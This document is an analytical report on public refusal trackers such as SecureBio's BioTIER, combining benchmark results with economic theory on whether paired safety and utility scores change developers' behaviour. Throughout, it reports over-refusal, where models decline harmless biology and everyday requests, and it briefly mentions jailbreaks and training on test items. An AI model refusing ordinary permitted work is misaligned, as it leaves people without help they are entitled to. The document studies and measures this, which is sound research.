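# Public refusal trackers and AI developers: does publishing safety and utility scores side by side change behaviour?

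## What a refusal tracker is and why its makers expect it to change behaviour

A refusal tracker is a public scorecard of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle requests they might decline. Its makers send the same requests to many models, count the refusals, publish the results, and repeat the test as developers release new models or change old ones. SpeechMap tracks responses to requests for contentious speech. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced a tracker for biology in July 2026 in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

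For each model, SecureBio publishes a safety score, which is the share of dangerous test requests that the model declines, and a utility score, which is the share of harmless test requests that it answers. SecureBio hopes that showing both will push developers towards models that do well on both. No published study appears to have isolated a tracker's effect on developers, so any judgement about whether this works has to rest on other evidence.

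### Two errors, and two places where a refusal can start

A refusal is a response, or a block, that withholds the substance of what the user asked for. Under-refusal is answering a request that the model should have declined, such as explaining how to steal a car. Over-refusal is declining a request that it should have answered. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. They attribute such errors to oversensitivity to particular words.

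The refusal can come from the model itself, which its developer has trained to write something like "I can't help with that". It can also come from an API-level filter, a separate check that the developer runs on requests or answers. (The API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends requests to a model.) A user may not notice the difference, but a tester can, because the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text while a block by the filter carries a machine-readable label, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes such filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a response, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback.

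A tracker's score can change even when the model doesn't, because a developer can adjust the filter alone. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were plainly harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that the company had rewritten the filter's rules, retrained the filter, and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing.

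The same example shows that it can be hard to define a refusal. When Fable 5's filter flags a request, the request passes to Opus 5, a less capable model, which may well answer it. Anthropic also advises companies that build on its API to set up such a fallback themselves. A tester who has not done so would record a refusal where a paying customer sees an answer from Opus 5.

### Testing for both errors at once

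Before 2023, most safety tests of language models measured only under-refusal, where a model complies with unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to measure over-refusal, where a model refuses safe ones. They wrote 250 safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. They added 200 unsafe counterparts because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe requests alone. Where possible, they made these by changing only a word or two, so "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person".

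In *OR-Bench* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Cui, Chiang and colleagues generated harmless test requests in bulk. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones, then used three others to screen out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000. They also included 600 toxic requests as a check on models that answer anything. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic requests also tended to reject more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both lists ranked the models in the same order. A high safety score on its own may therefore reflect a good deal of indiscriminate refusing.

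XSTest also gave an early hint that developers react to results like these. Llama 2 originally came with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, and with it the model fully refused 38% of the safe requests. After Röttger and colleagues published an earlier draft, Meta's researchers dropped the prompt, and without it the model fully refused 14%. The French company Mistral had the opposite problem, because its model complied with even the worst requests. Shortly after Röttger and colleagues sent Mistral the evidence, the company produced a version with protective instructions, which fully refused 9.6% of the safe requests, up from 0.8%.

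Two anecdotes in footnotes by the people who ran the test are weak evidence, and they say Meta was also responding to other criticism. But the Mistral case does show why a second score might be useful, because fixing one error caused the other.

### How BioTIER arrives at its two scores

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind SecureBio's tracker. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 requests by hand, and each request went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval.

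A model should refuse 398 of them. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse them for practically everyone. The other 149 concern dual-use research, meaning legitimate work with notable potential for misuse. Verified scientists should be able to get answers to those, but the general public, whose access the tracker tests, should not.

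A model should answer the remaining 144 requests, which cover 24 themes with six requests each. Ten of the themes were deliberately chosen to contain harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous ones, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. These borderline requests make up 60 of the 144, a larger share than in the biology questions a typical student asks. A model that scores 85% on utility therefore probably refuses fewer than 15% of students' questions.

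Each model receives each request ten times, as a single message, with no tools and no earlier conversation. The scoring then goes in steps:

1. If the reply carries the label of a filter or a refusal, it counts as a refusal.
2. If the reply contains text, three smaller models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judge whether the specific substance that the user wanted is there, and the majority decides. The three reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they graded.
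3. If the reply is empty, the graders judge the model's reasoning instead, where SecureBio can recover it.
4. If there is no reasoning to read either, the reply counts as a refusal.

The safety score is the average refusal rate over the 398 dangerous requests, so a request the model declines in seven of ten runs counts as 70%. The utility score is the average answer rate over the 144 harmless requests.

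Under the rule in the second step, a response that gives the substance counts as an answer even if it carries warnings and disclaimers, and a generic response that avoids the substance counts as a refusal. When Llama 2 was asked about killing time at an airport, its reply began with a reprimand and then listed some ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues would call that a partial refusal, but BioTIER's rule counts it as an answer. The graders also do not check whether an answer is right, so a confident but useless reply to a dangerous request lowers a model's safety score as much as an accurate one. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the safety score as a measure of refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information, not as a measure of how much help a malicious user would get.

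The scores are public, but the requests are not, apart from a few printed examples. SecureBio gives the requests to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who apply. This helps developers test a model before release, but it also raises the worry that they could train the model to score well on these requests. Everyone else has to trust that the requests were sorted correctly into dangerous and harmless.

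### What the tracker adds to a benchmark or a company's own figures

BioTIER is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The tracker is the practice of rerunning that benchmark and publishing the results. Many benchmarks have no such follow-up. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also pairs routine biology research tasks (61) with tasks that conceal a hazard (46), but it offers a comparison at only one point in time.

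Trackers need to repeat their tests because developers sometimes change their safeguards without saying so. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a tracker that reruns its tests every two weeks on text about 421 social topics and posts the results on a website. In August 2025 it detected a substantial, unannounced rise in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on text related to Israel, which a single audit in July would have missed. SecureBio likewise retested four models and found that the results for three had changed by more than ten percentage points on the dangerous requests. It also runs a wider dashboard of biology tests, using the same configuration for every model so that the scores are comparable.

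The problem with a company's own report is that the company chooses which numbers to publish. Anthropic's 85% figure describes the reduction in needless blocks of harmless content. Anthropic gives no matching figure for dangerous content, only an assurance, which may be true, that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. An outside tracker with a fixed pair of scores takes the choice of numbers away from the developer.

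### From a published score to a change in behaviour

By displaying the two scores side by side, Marshall and colleagues aim to establish "a balanced incentive structure for model developers". Readers would easily spot models that both refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, as well as those that sacrifice one for the other. SecureBio says more mildly that the tracker will encourage developers to adopt more nuanced safeguards. Both are statements of intent, with no evidence yet from developers.

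A model that refuses everything scores 100% for safety and zero for utility, and a model that answers everything scores the reverse, so neither strategy looks good when both scores are published. Marshall and colleagues do not say who would reward the good model or punish the bad one, and published scores do not hurt a developer unless somebody acts on them.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) studied laws that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, in forms such as nutrition labels and school report cards. It describes an "action cycle" in which a disclosure system produces new information, and the people who use it notice it, weigh it and act differently as a result. The organisation then notices and weighs their actions, and responds. *Full Disclosure*, a later book by Fung, Graham and Weil, gives the idea its own chapter, which opens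 with the heading "A Complex Chain Reaction".

Their cases are government mandates, whereas SecureBio cannot compel anyone. It has little need to, since it can query the models and grade the replies itself, but the tracker's effect then depends partly on how good the grading is. A refusal tracker changes behaviour through roughly these steps: the score is valid, SecureBio publishes it, someone who matters to the developer reads it, the developer responds, and the response improves how the model behaves with real users. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

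There is already some doubt about whether BioTIER's scores are valid in every case. BioTIER uses single messages in English and leaves out jailbreaks (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), so a model with a high safety score might still answer dangerous requests over a longer conversation. Deciding which requests are dangerous also takes judgement, and Marshall and colleagues concede that some borderline cases may remain.

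SecureBio has published its scores, which looks like the easy part. But Fung and colleagues count a rating as a transparency system only if users can see the facts behind it. BioTIER fails that test for ordinary readers, which is understandable given what the requests ask for.

The claim seems weakest in assuming that readers will act on the scores. Fung and colleagues find that people use new information when it helps with something they already want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and makes sense to them. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and keep asking their doctors and relatives. A firm that wants a model to write software has little reason to look up biology refusals. A university virology laboratory does have a reason, but it would care about the utility score. If customers like that are the only readers who act, publishing both scores would only push developers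 towards answering more. Other readers, such as regulators or the developer's safety staff, would have to act on the safety score to balance that pressure.

A developer that wants to respond can do so quickly. Fung and colleagues point out that car makers, with a design cycle of three to four years, may be unable to react promptly when sales of rollover-prone models fall. Anthropic reworked Fable 5's biology filter in a matter of weeks. Some responses may even come before publication. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases came out. A developer that expects a bad score might likewise act before the score exists, and a comparison that starts on the day of publication would miss the change. Other developers may respond without any pressure, because they learned from the test about a fault they had not known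 about. That would be a benefit of testing rather than the effect of an incentive, since a private email might have produced the same response.

Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure that has effects, meaning it changes behaviour, from disclosure that is effective, meaning the change serves the policy's aim. In their example, a shopper reads the new label and picks cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label changed what the shopper bought but did nothing to reduce heart disease, which was Congress's aim. The equivalent for a refusal tracker would be a filter that catches every request like BioTIER's but still lets the model answer the same question when it is asked in French or spread over five messages.

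## Theory: what developers should do when one score or two are published

A developer can raise its safety score by making its model better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which takes research, or by making it refuse more requests of every kind, which may only require changing a filter's settings. SecureBio wants to encourage the first approach. Whether a second score helps depends on how much effort each approach takes and who rewards it. Economists have modelled problems of this kind for decades.

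### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose an AI model, or the filter around it, gives each request a danger signal, a number that is higher when the request looks more dangerous. The signal is noisy. For harmless requests it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). For dangerous requests it follows N(d,1), the same curve shifted right by d. The developer picks a threshold c, and the model refuses every request whose signal is above c. A larger d means the system distinguishes the two kinds of request more reliably, while c only sets how cautious it is.

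The safety score is Φ(d − c) and the utility score is Φ(c), where Φ(z) is the share of the area under the N(0,1) curve that lies below z. Lowering c raises the safety score and lowers the utility score. Raising d raises the safety score and leaves the utility score unchanged.

| | d | c | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68.2 points |
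| Lower threshold | 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 47.7 points |
| Better detection | 3 | 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 81.8 points |

The developers in the last two rows have the same safety score, although one has done the research and the other turns away half of its legitimate requests. Nobody could tell them apart from a one-sided scorecard. With both scores a reader can, because two numbers are enough to solve for two unknowns:

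d = Φ⁻¹(safety score) + Φ⁻¹(utility score)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage back into a position on the bell curve. The developer with the lower threshold has scores of 97.7% and 50%, which give 2 + 0 = 2, so its detection is no better than before. The other developer has scores of 97.7% and 84.1%, which give 2 + 1 = 3.

Youden's J, in the last column, is a simpler summary from medical testing. It is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, which equals the safety score plus the utility score minus 100. A model gets zero if it refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random.

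J weights a point of under-refusal and a point of over-refusal equally, which few people would accept for pandemic pathogens. With d = 2, a developer that minds under-refusal e² (about 7.4) times as much should choose c = 0, even though this would lower its J from 68.2 to 47.7. J can also rise when detection hasn't improved, since the same developer would gain 20.5 points by moving c back to 1. The formula for d avoids this problem, but only if the signals follow bell curves of equal width.

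Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, changed the threshold on a real filter. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, in front of a small Qwen model and tested the pair partly on XSTest's requests. With a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 7.5% of the unsafe requests and refused 10.8% of the safe ones, for a J of 81.7 points. At 0.765, it answered 14.5% and refused 4.0%, for a J of 81.5. Raising the threshold reduced safety by seven points and increased utility by about seven.

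The same change raised J from 86.8 to 91.4 on a larger mix with 520 harmful requests from another set, AdvBench. Jev detects AdvBench's requests so easily that a laxer threshold lets hardly any more of them through. So d depends on the test as well as the system, and a tester's choice of harmful requests can make the same change look neutral or like an improvement.

They also tried adding a second check on the answers to borderline requests, which is closer to raising d. With refusals of safe requests held at 4.0%, the check cut the share of XSTest's unsafe requests that were answered from 14.5% to 12.5%. But when they tuned the thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest, the best policy used no second check. The experiment was small and relied on keywords to spot the model's own refusals. Still, a tracker's designers should worry about the situation it found, in which the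 threshold was easy to move and detection was hard to improve.

### Where the effort goes

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how employers should pay workers when some of their tasks are easier to measure than others. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her classes the test answers.

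In their model, the worker chooses an amount of effort tᵢ for each task, at a total private cost C(t). The employer sees a noisy measure of each effort, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, and pays a fixed sum plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ and so on, so αᵢ is the reward for one more unit on measure i. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward equals the cost of a little more:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

The result depends on C₁₂, which is how much dearer extra effort on task 2 becomes when the worker does more of task 1. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a higher reward for task 1 draws effort away from task 2. If it is negative, they are complements, and rewarding one task helps the other. When the employer cannot measure task 2 at all, the best reward for task 1 is

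α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply the cost of each task rises, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure. The numerator is the value of task 1 minus the value of the task 2 effort that it displaces. If the displaced effort is worth at least as much as the gain, the employer should not reward task 1.

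SecureBio pays no wages, so for a tracker α has to stand for whatever a developer gains from a higher score, such as customers or a regulator's goodwill. Suppose a developer has three tasks: declining dangerous requests, answering harmless ones, and something that nobody scores, such as resisting jailbreaks or giving accurate answers. Let the cost of effort be ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) + ½(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃), which makes all three substitutes. Without a tracker, the reward for each task is 1, and publishing a score raises the reward for that task to 1.5. Solving αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) gives these efforts:

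| | Declining dangerous requests | Answering harmless requests | Unscored quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores published | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety score only | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These invented numbers illustrate what can happen when all the tasks compete for the same staff and computing power. Publishing the second score more than reverses the damage that the first did to the handling of harmless requests, but it also eliminates the remaining effort on the unscored quality. Nursing homes provide a real test, because regulators publish some measures of care and not others.

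Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. If the job is worthless without some quality that the homeowner cannot measure, the best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time. By analogy, if refusals are worthless in a model that anyone can jailbreak, rewarding refusal scores would be worse than rewarding nothing.

That is probably too pessimistic. A safeguard that stops casual users has some value even if experts can bypass it. The tasks also may not be substitutes. Moving the threshold trades one score against the other by definition, but research that raises d can improve both, and a system that identifies dangerous requests more accurately may well be harder to jailbreak. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A large developer could similarly have one team work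 on refusal scores and another on jailbreaks, though the two would still compete for budget.

If readers reward a point on either score equally, a developer should set c at d/2, halfway between the two curves. J at that threshold is 68.3 points when d is 2, 86.6 when d is 3 and 95.4 when d is 4. Raising d from 2 to 3 adds about 18 points and raising it from 3 to 4 adds about 9, so the developers with the worst detection have the most to gain from research. If readers reward only the safety score and the developer cares about nothing else, it can get 100% by refusing everything and has no reason to do research.

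In practice, users notice when a model refuses a harmless question but not when it answers somebody else's dangerous one. Customers who can easily switch to a rival therefore put some pressure on developers not to over-refuse, even if nobody publishes a utility score. So a safety-only scorecard is less harmful than the simple theory implies, and a utility-only scorecard looks like the worst option.

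### What comparison with rivals adds

A safety score of 85% is hard to judge if outsiders don't know how difficult it would be to reach 95%. Rivals' scores give them a standard for comparison. Shleifer (1985) developed this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* for regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut their costs. Under his scheme, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. A firm keeps what it saves by cutting its own costs and loses money if it is wasteful, so each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting. He notes that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals in a very similar way.

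The scheme works if the firms are identical, or if the regulator can see how they differ and allow for it. AI developers differ in ways that affect refusals. A company that lets anyone download and run its model cannot apply an API-level filter to every copy. If a company has a separate access programme for verified scientists, it can refuse more in its public service without shutting those scientists out. A league table that ignores such differences will partly reward developers for their circumstances.

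Shleifer's firms also have money at stake, as do the hospitals in *Searching for the Best Yardstick*, a study of a Medicare programme that compares hospitals on quality of care. Medicare withholds 2% of its payments to hospitals, an estimated $1.9 billion in the 2021 fiscal year, and redistributes the money according to their relative performance. SecureBio has no such payments to redistribute, so any stakes for developers have to come from its readers.

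Competition doesn't solve the problem of unmeasured quality either. In *Yardstick Competition when Quality is Endogenous*, Koehler (2006) let firms in a yardstick scheme choose both their costs and the quality of their service, and found that quality falls to zero. A hospital that competes only on cost gains nothing by spending money on good care. A developer under pressure to beat its rivals on two scores would have a similar reason to spend less on whatever those scores don't measure.

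Competition on two scores may not lead every developer to do well on both. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several capabilities. Each developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted across the capabilities, minus the cost of the investment. Developers who are similarly good at turning money into each capability can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in one capability as in the other, and each invests only in its stronger one.

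On a refusal tracker, that would mean one company leading on safety and another on utility, with each able to advertise its lead. Raman and colleagues find a less extreme pattern in data from LM Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers: developers improve more in the categories where they lag, but keep some of their particular advantages. However, those categories cover capabilities that users want for themselves, whereas few users want a model to refuse more.

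Some developers may have no reason to compete. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a company benefits only from having the top model on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the one for models that anyone can download. If buyers reward only the top model, a developer in eighth place gains nothing by climbing to sixth. A tracker that lets readers compare only similar models would give more developers a reason to try for first place.

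### Why developers might publish their own scores

Developers could also test their own models and publish the results, and a well-known argument implies that they should do so without being forced. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label gives no number, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller can't gain by being vague, so the label gives the true number.

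With refusal scores, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The developer with the best score publishes it.
2. Readers now think less of the developers who have said nothing.
3. The best of those publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for the rest.
4. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and everyone knows why.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about his product. Both proofs need demanding assumptions: the seller knows the facts and can state them at negligible cost, and buyers can check them and treat silence as bad news.

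Refusal scores fit these assumptions badly. Without a common test, outsiders have trouble checking a company's figure, and it may not be comparable with a rival's. Details about where a safeguard fails could help an attacker, so a company has a legitimate reason not to publish them. Readers may also be unsure whether the company has a clear result to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and pass for one with no results, so buyers overrate the product.

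Milgrom also describes a case even closer to a company's launch announcement. If buyers can take in only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. Anthropic published an 85% figure for biology blocks but no counterpart for dangerous requests. That fits the pattern, though the company may have had other reasons for omitting the second number.

A tracker changes several of these conditions. SecureBio can test a model without the developer's consent, so developers can't hide a bad score for long by not publishing it. SecureBio also chooses which two scores readers see. Developers can get its requests before a launch, so having no results becomes a weaker excuse. If the theory is right, developers who expect to do well should start putting both scores in their launch documents, and readers should become suspicious of those who don't.

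### When higher stakes make a score less informative

The discussion so far has assumed that scores mean the same thing however much depends on them. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability. The natural action is what someone would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and gaming ability is how easily they can push the visible result above that level. As the stakes rise, the result becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

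A follow-up by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), writes the visible result as

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and β is how strongly decisions depend on it. Take m = 1 and two developers. The first would score 80 if nothing depended on the test, and has no gaming ability. The second would score 60 but has a γ of 30. When β is 0, readers see 80 and 60. When β is 1, they see 80 and 90, and the worse developer comes out ahead.

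If η and γ vary equally and independently across developers, and again with m = 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is 1/(1 + β²). This share is 100% when nothing depends on the score (β = 0), 80% when β is 0.5, 50% when β is 1, and 20% when β is 2. It falls because developers differ in their ability to game the score; if they could all inflate their scores by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same.

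The two economists show that letting more people see a result can make it less informative for those who were already using it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a tracker will become influential. A developer's safety staff might learn a lot from BioTIER while few others look at it, but less once large customers start choosing models by it. Sharing the requests with developers also raises m.

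Frankel and Kartik advise reacting less strongly to a gameable score than its track record seems to justify. In their illustration, a decision-maker who ignores gaming gives the score a weight (β) of 1. One who keeps adjusting to the latest data settles at 0.7, but would make more accurate decisions by committing to 0.6. A government that buys a lot of AI might be able to make that kind of commitment. Competing customers probably can't, because each does best by using all the information in the score.

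The tester can also respond to gaming by combining scores. In the model in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an intermediary combines several gameable measures into one score, and giving decision-makers this coarser information can improve their predictions. That is an argument against showing two raw percentages. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, supports showing both, because it finds that a worker with two tasks divides effort more evenly when the weights on the tasks are uncertain. A tracker that ranked models by J would fix the weights at one to one, whereas publishing the two scores separately makes developers guess how readers will weigh them.

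Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that making a test somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when most of the variation in scores comes from gaming and buyers pay according to the score. Buyers trust the score more, and the reward for inflating it rises faster than the difficulty of doing so. This doesn't happen when the score only decides who gets a fixed set of places.

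Evidence from one real exam goes against the muddling result. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same exam either for school accountability, with little at stake for them, or for admission to the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, as one would expect if richer families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how the students did at university. Preparing for an exam may teach something useful, or the students who prepare well may also do well later.

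Something similar could be true of AI developers, since a company with enough skilled staff to train for a test may also be good at building safeguards that work elsewhere. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value. If training on BioTIER's requests also improves how a model handles other dangerous requests, higher stakes could do more good than harm. If the training only teaches the model to recognise those 398 requests, their result should hold.

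### Predictions

Publishing two scores should work better than publishing a safety score alone when readers reward both and the developer can still improve its detection with reasonable effort. The advantage should be largest where users cannot easily switch to another model, because they are then least able to punish over-refusal. Evidence for this would be a rise in d, calculated from both scores, that is faster after publication than before and faster than on similar requests that no tracker covers. A rise in J is weaker evidence, because a developer that started with a badly placed threshold can raise J by moving the threshold.

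A developer should move only its threshold when better detection is expensive and one group of readers matters much more than the others. One score would then rise while the other falls, and d would stay roughly the same. For example, a developer might go from 84.1% on both scores to 97.7% for safety and 50% for utility. A developer that uses an API-level filter could make this change within days, without a new model. Pressure from a regulator should move the threshold down, and pressure from paying customers should move it up.

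A developer should ignore both scores if nobody it depends on acts on them, if only first place counts and the developer cannot reach it, or if its customers disagree with SecureBio about which requests are dangerous. Its scores may still rise, since models improve for other reasons, but publication should not affect the trend.

Gaming would raise the published scores just as real improvement would, so detecting it takes other tests. If developers are training on the requests they know, their scores on those requests should improve more than their scores on a hold-out set, which the tester keeps secret, and more than their results on jailbreaks and longer conversations. The gap should be wider for developers who have received SecureBio's requests, and it should grow as more customers and regulators rely on the scores.

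## Comparisons of models at one moment: what the paired scores show

Publishing two scores instead of one can help only if models differ in ways that one score would hide. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026, shortly before SecureBio announced its tracker. Several AI firms had helped to pay for BioTIER's development, so some may have known about the tracker in advance, but the results mostly show how models scored before it could affect their developers.

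### BioTIER's results for 52 models

Safety scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Utility scores varied much less. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, and Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%. A scorecard would therefore rank Sonnet 4.6 first if it reported only safety and last if it reported only utility.

The last column of the table below applies the threshold model from the previous section. It shows the utility score each system would get if they could all tell dangerous requests from harmless ones equally well (d = 2.75) and developers differed only in how cautious they were. A range in a cell covers a group of models that includes the one named.

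| Model | Safety score | Utility score | Youden's J (points) | Predicted utility if d = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 95.5% | 78.7% | 74.2 | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% | 81.2–84.3 | 86.8% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% | 75.5–78.0 | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 73.4% | 98–100% | 71.4–73.4 | 98.3% |
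| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 5.6% | 98–100% | 3.6–5.6 | 100.0% |

A single value of d, the measure of detection, can account for the scores of GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.8, although their safety scores are more than 20 points apart. Much of that gap could therefore come from different refusal thresholds, with no difference in detection. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refuse about seven percentage points more of the harmless requests than predicted.

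DeepSeek-V3.1 also fits, but that means little, because a model that refuses almost nothing will have a utility score near 100% whatever its d. Each request counts for 0.7 points of the utility score, so for most of the 52 models the score is too close to 100% to measure d precisely. This makes it hard to detect the tracker's effect through a rise in d.

Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 harmless requests in at least seven of ten runs, and 23 of them were close to the boundary with dangerous subjects. It refused 38% of the 60 requests close to the boundary, against 12% of the other 84. It refused five of the six questions about how pathogens evolve and four of the six about the history and politics of biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's safeguards are too strict at the margin but don't restrict biology in general. That seems broadly right, though Sonnet 4.6 also refused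 three of the six requests about protein engineering, which SecureBio does not class as close to the boundary.

The four strictest models, all from Anthropic, had a gap on the same theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety reasons. It accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous requests that each of them answered. Most of the 52 models answered all 12 requests on that theme. Either developers have overlooked the theme or they don't agree with SecureBio that it is dangerous. The public scores don't identify the theme, but a developer can find out which it is by obtaining the requests.

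### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three requests about designing or analysing proteins. The requests in each set share the same task and differ only in its subject. In one set, the user asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. Weidener and colleagues class these requests as benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively. In May 2026 they sent all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each.

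Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of the requests, more than any other model. But it refused 91.5% of the benign requests and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, so its J is only 3.8 points (0.038 on the scale that Weidener and colleagues use). Grok 4.20 had the seventh-highest overall refusal rate, at 46.3%. It refused 3.0% of the benign requests and 81.7% of the dual-use ones, for a J of 78.7 points, the highest in the group. Ranking the models by overall refusal rate would therefore favour Moonshot, even though its model hardly distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones.

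This assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use requests, which is debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Wintermute and colleagues class a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin as routine in their own benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, because the work resembles antivenom research. A developer whose model refused both requests would gain on RefusalBench but look overcautious on BioSecBench-Refusal.

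Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no research justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use requests. Its J is therefore 13.2 points if the dual-use requests count as the dangerous ones, and 92.2 points if the 15 harmful requests do. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the same switch lowers J from 37.9 points to 6.4.

The paper uses the dual-use version for its main analysis. The *RefusalBench* website, run by Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the paper, ranks models by the other version and calls that version the paper's headline measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro is eighth of 19 in the paper and third of 22 on the website. GPT-5.4 Mini is fifth in the paper and 19th on the website. Google could reasonably conclude from the website that it has little left to fix, and from the paper that its model lets most dual-use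 requests through.

### Answers that are neither a refusal nor full help

Weidener and colleagues sorted responses into five classes: full answers, partial answers with caveats, deflections, outright refusals, and responses with no useful content. Their refusal rate combines deflections and outright refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16.2% of the dual-use requests and partially answered 64.3%. DeepSeek R1 never refused, but 36.2% of its answers were partial.

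Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. About a third of those partial answers (175 of 540) cited a safety concern. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons. Weidener and colleagues did not grade how dangerous the content was, and they say it could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject.

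BioTIER's grading rule would separate those two extremes correctly, but it would give a polite deflection the same credit as a clear refusal. It also wouldn't record whether an answer left out the most dangerous step, so a developer that taught its model to leave out that step might make the model safer without raising its safety score.

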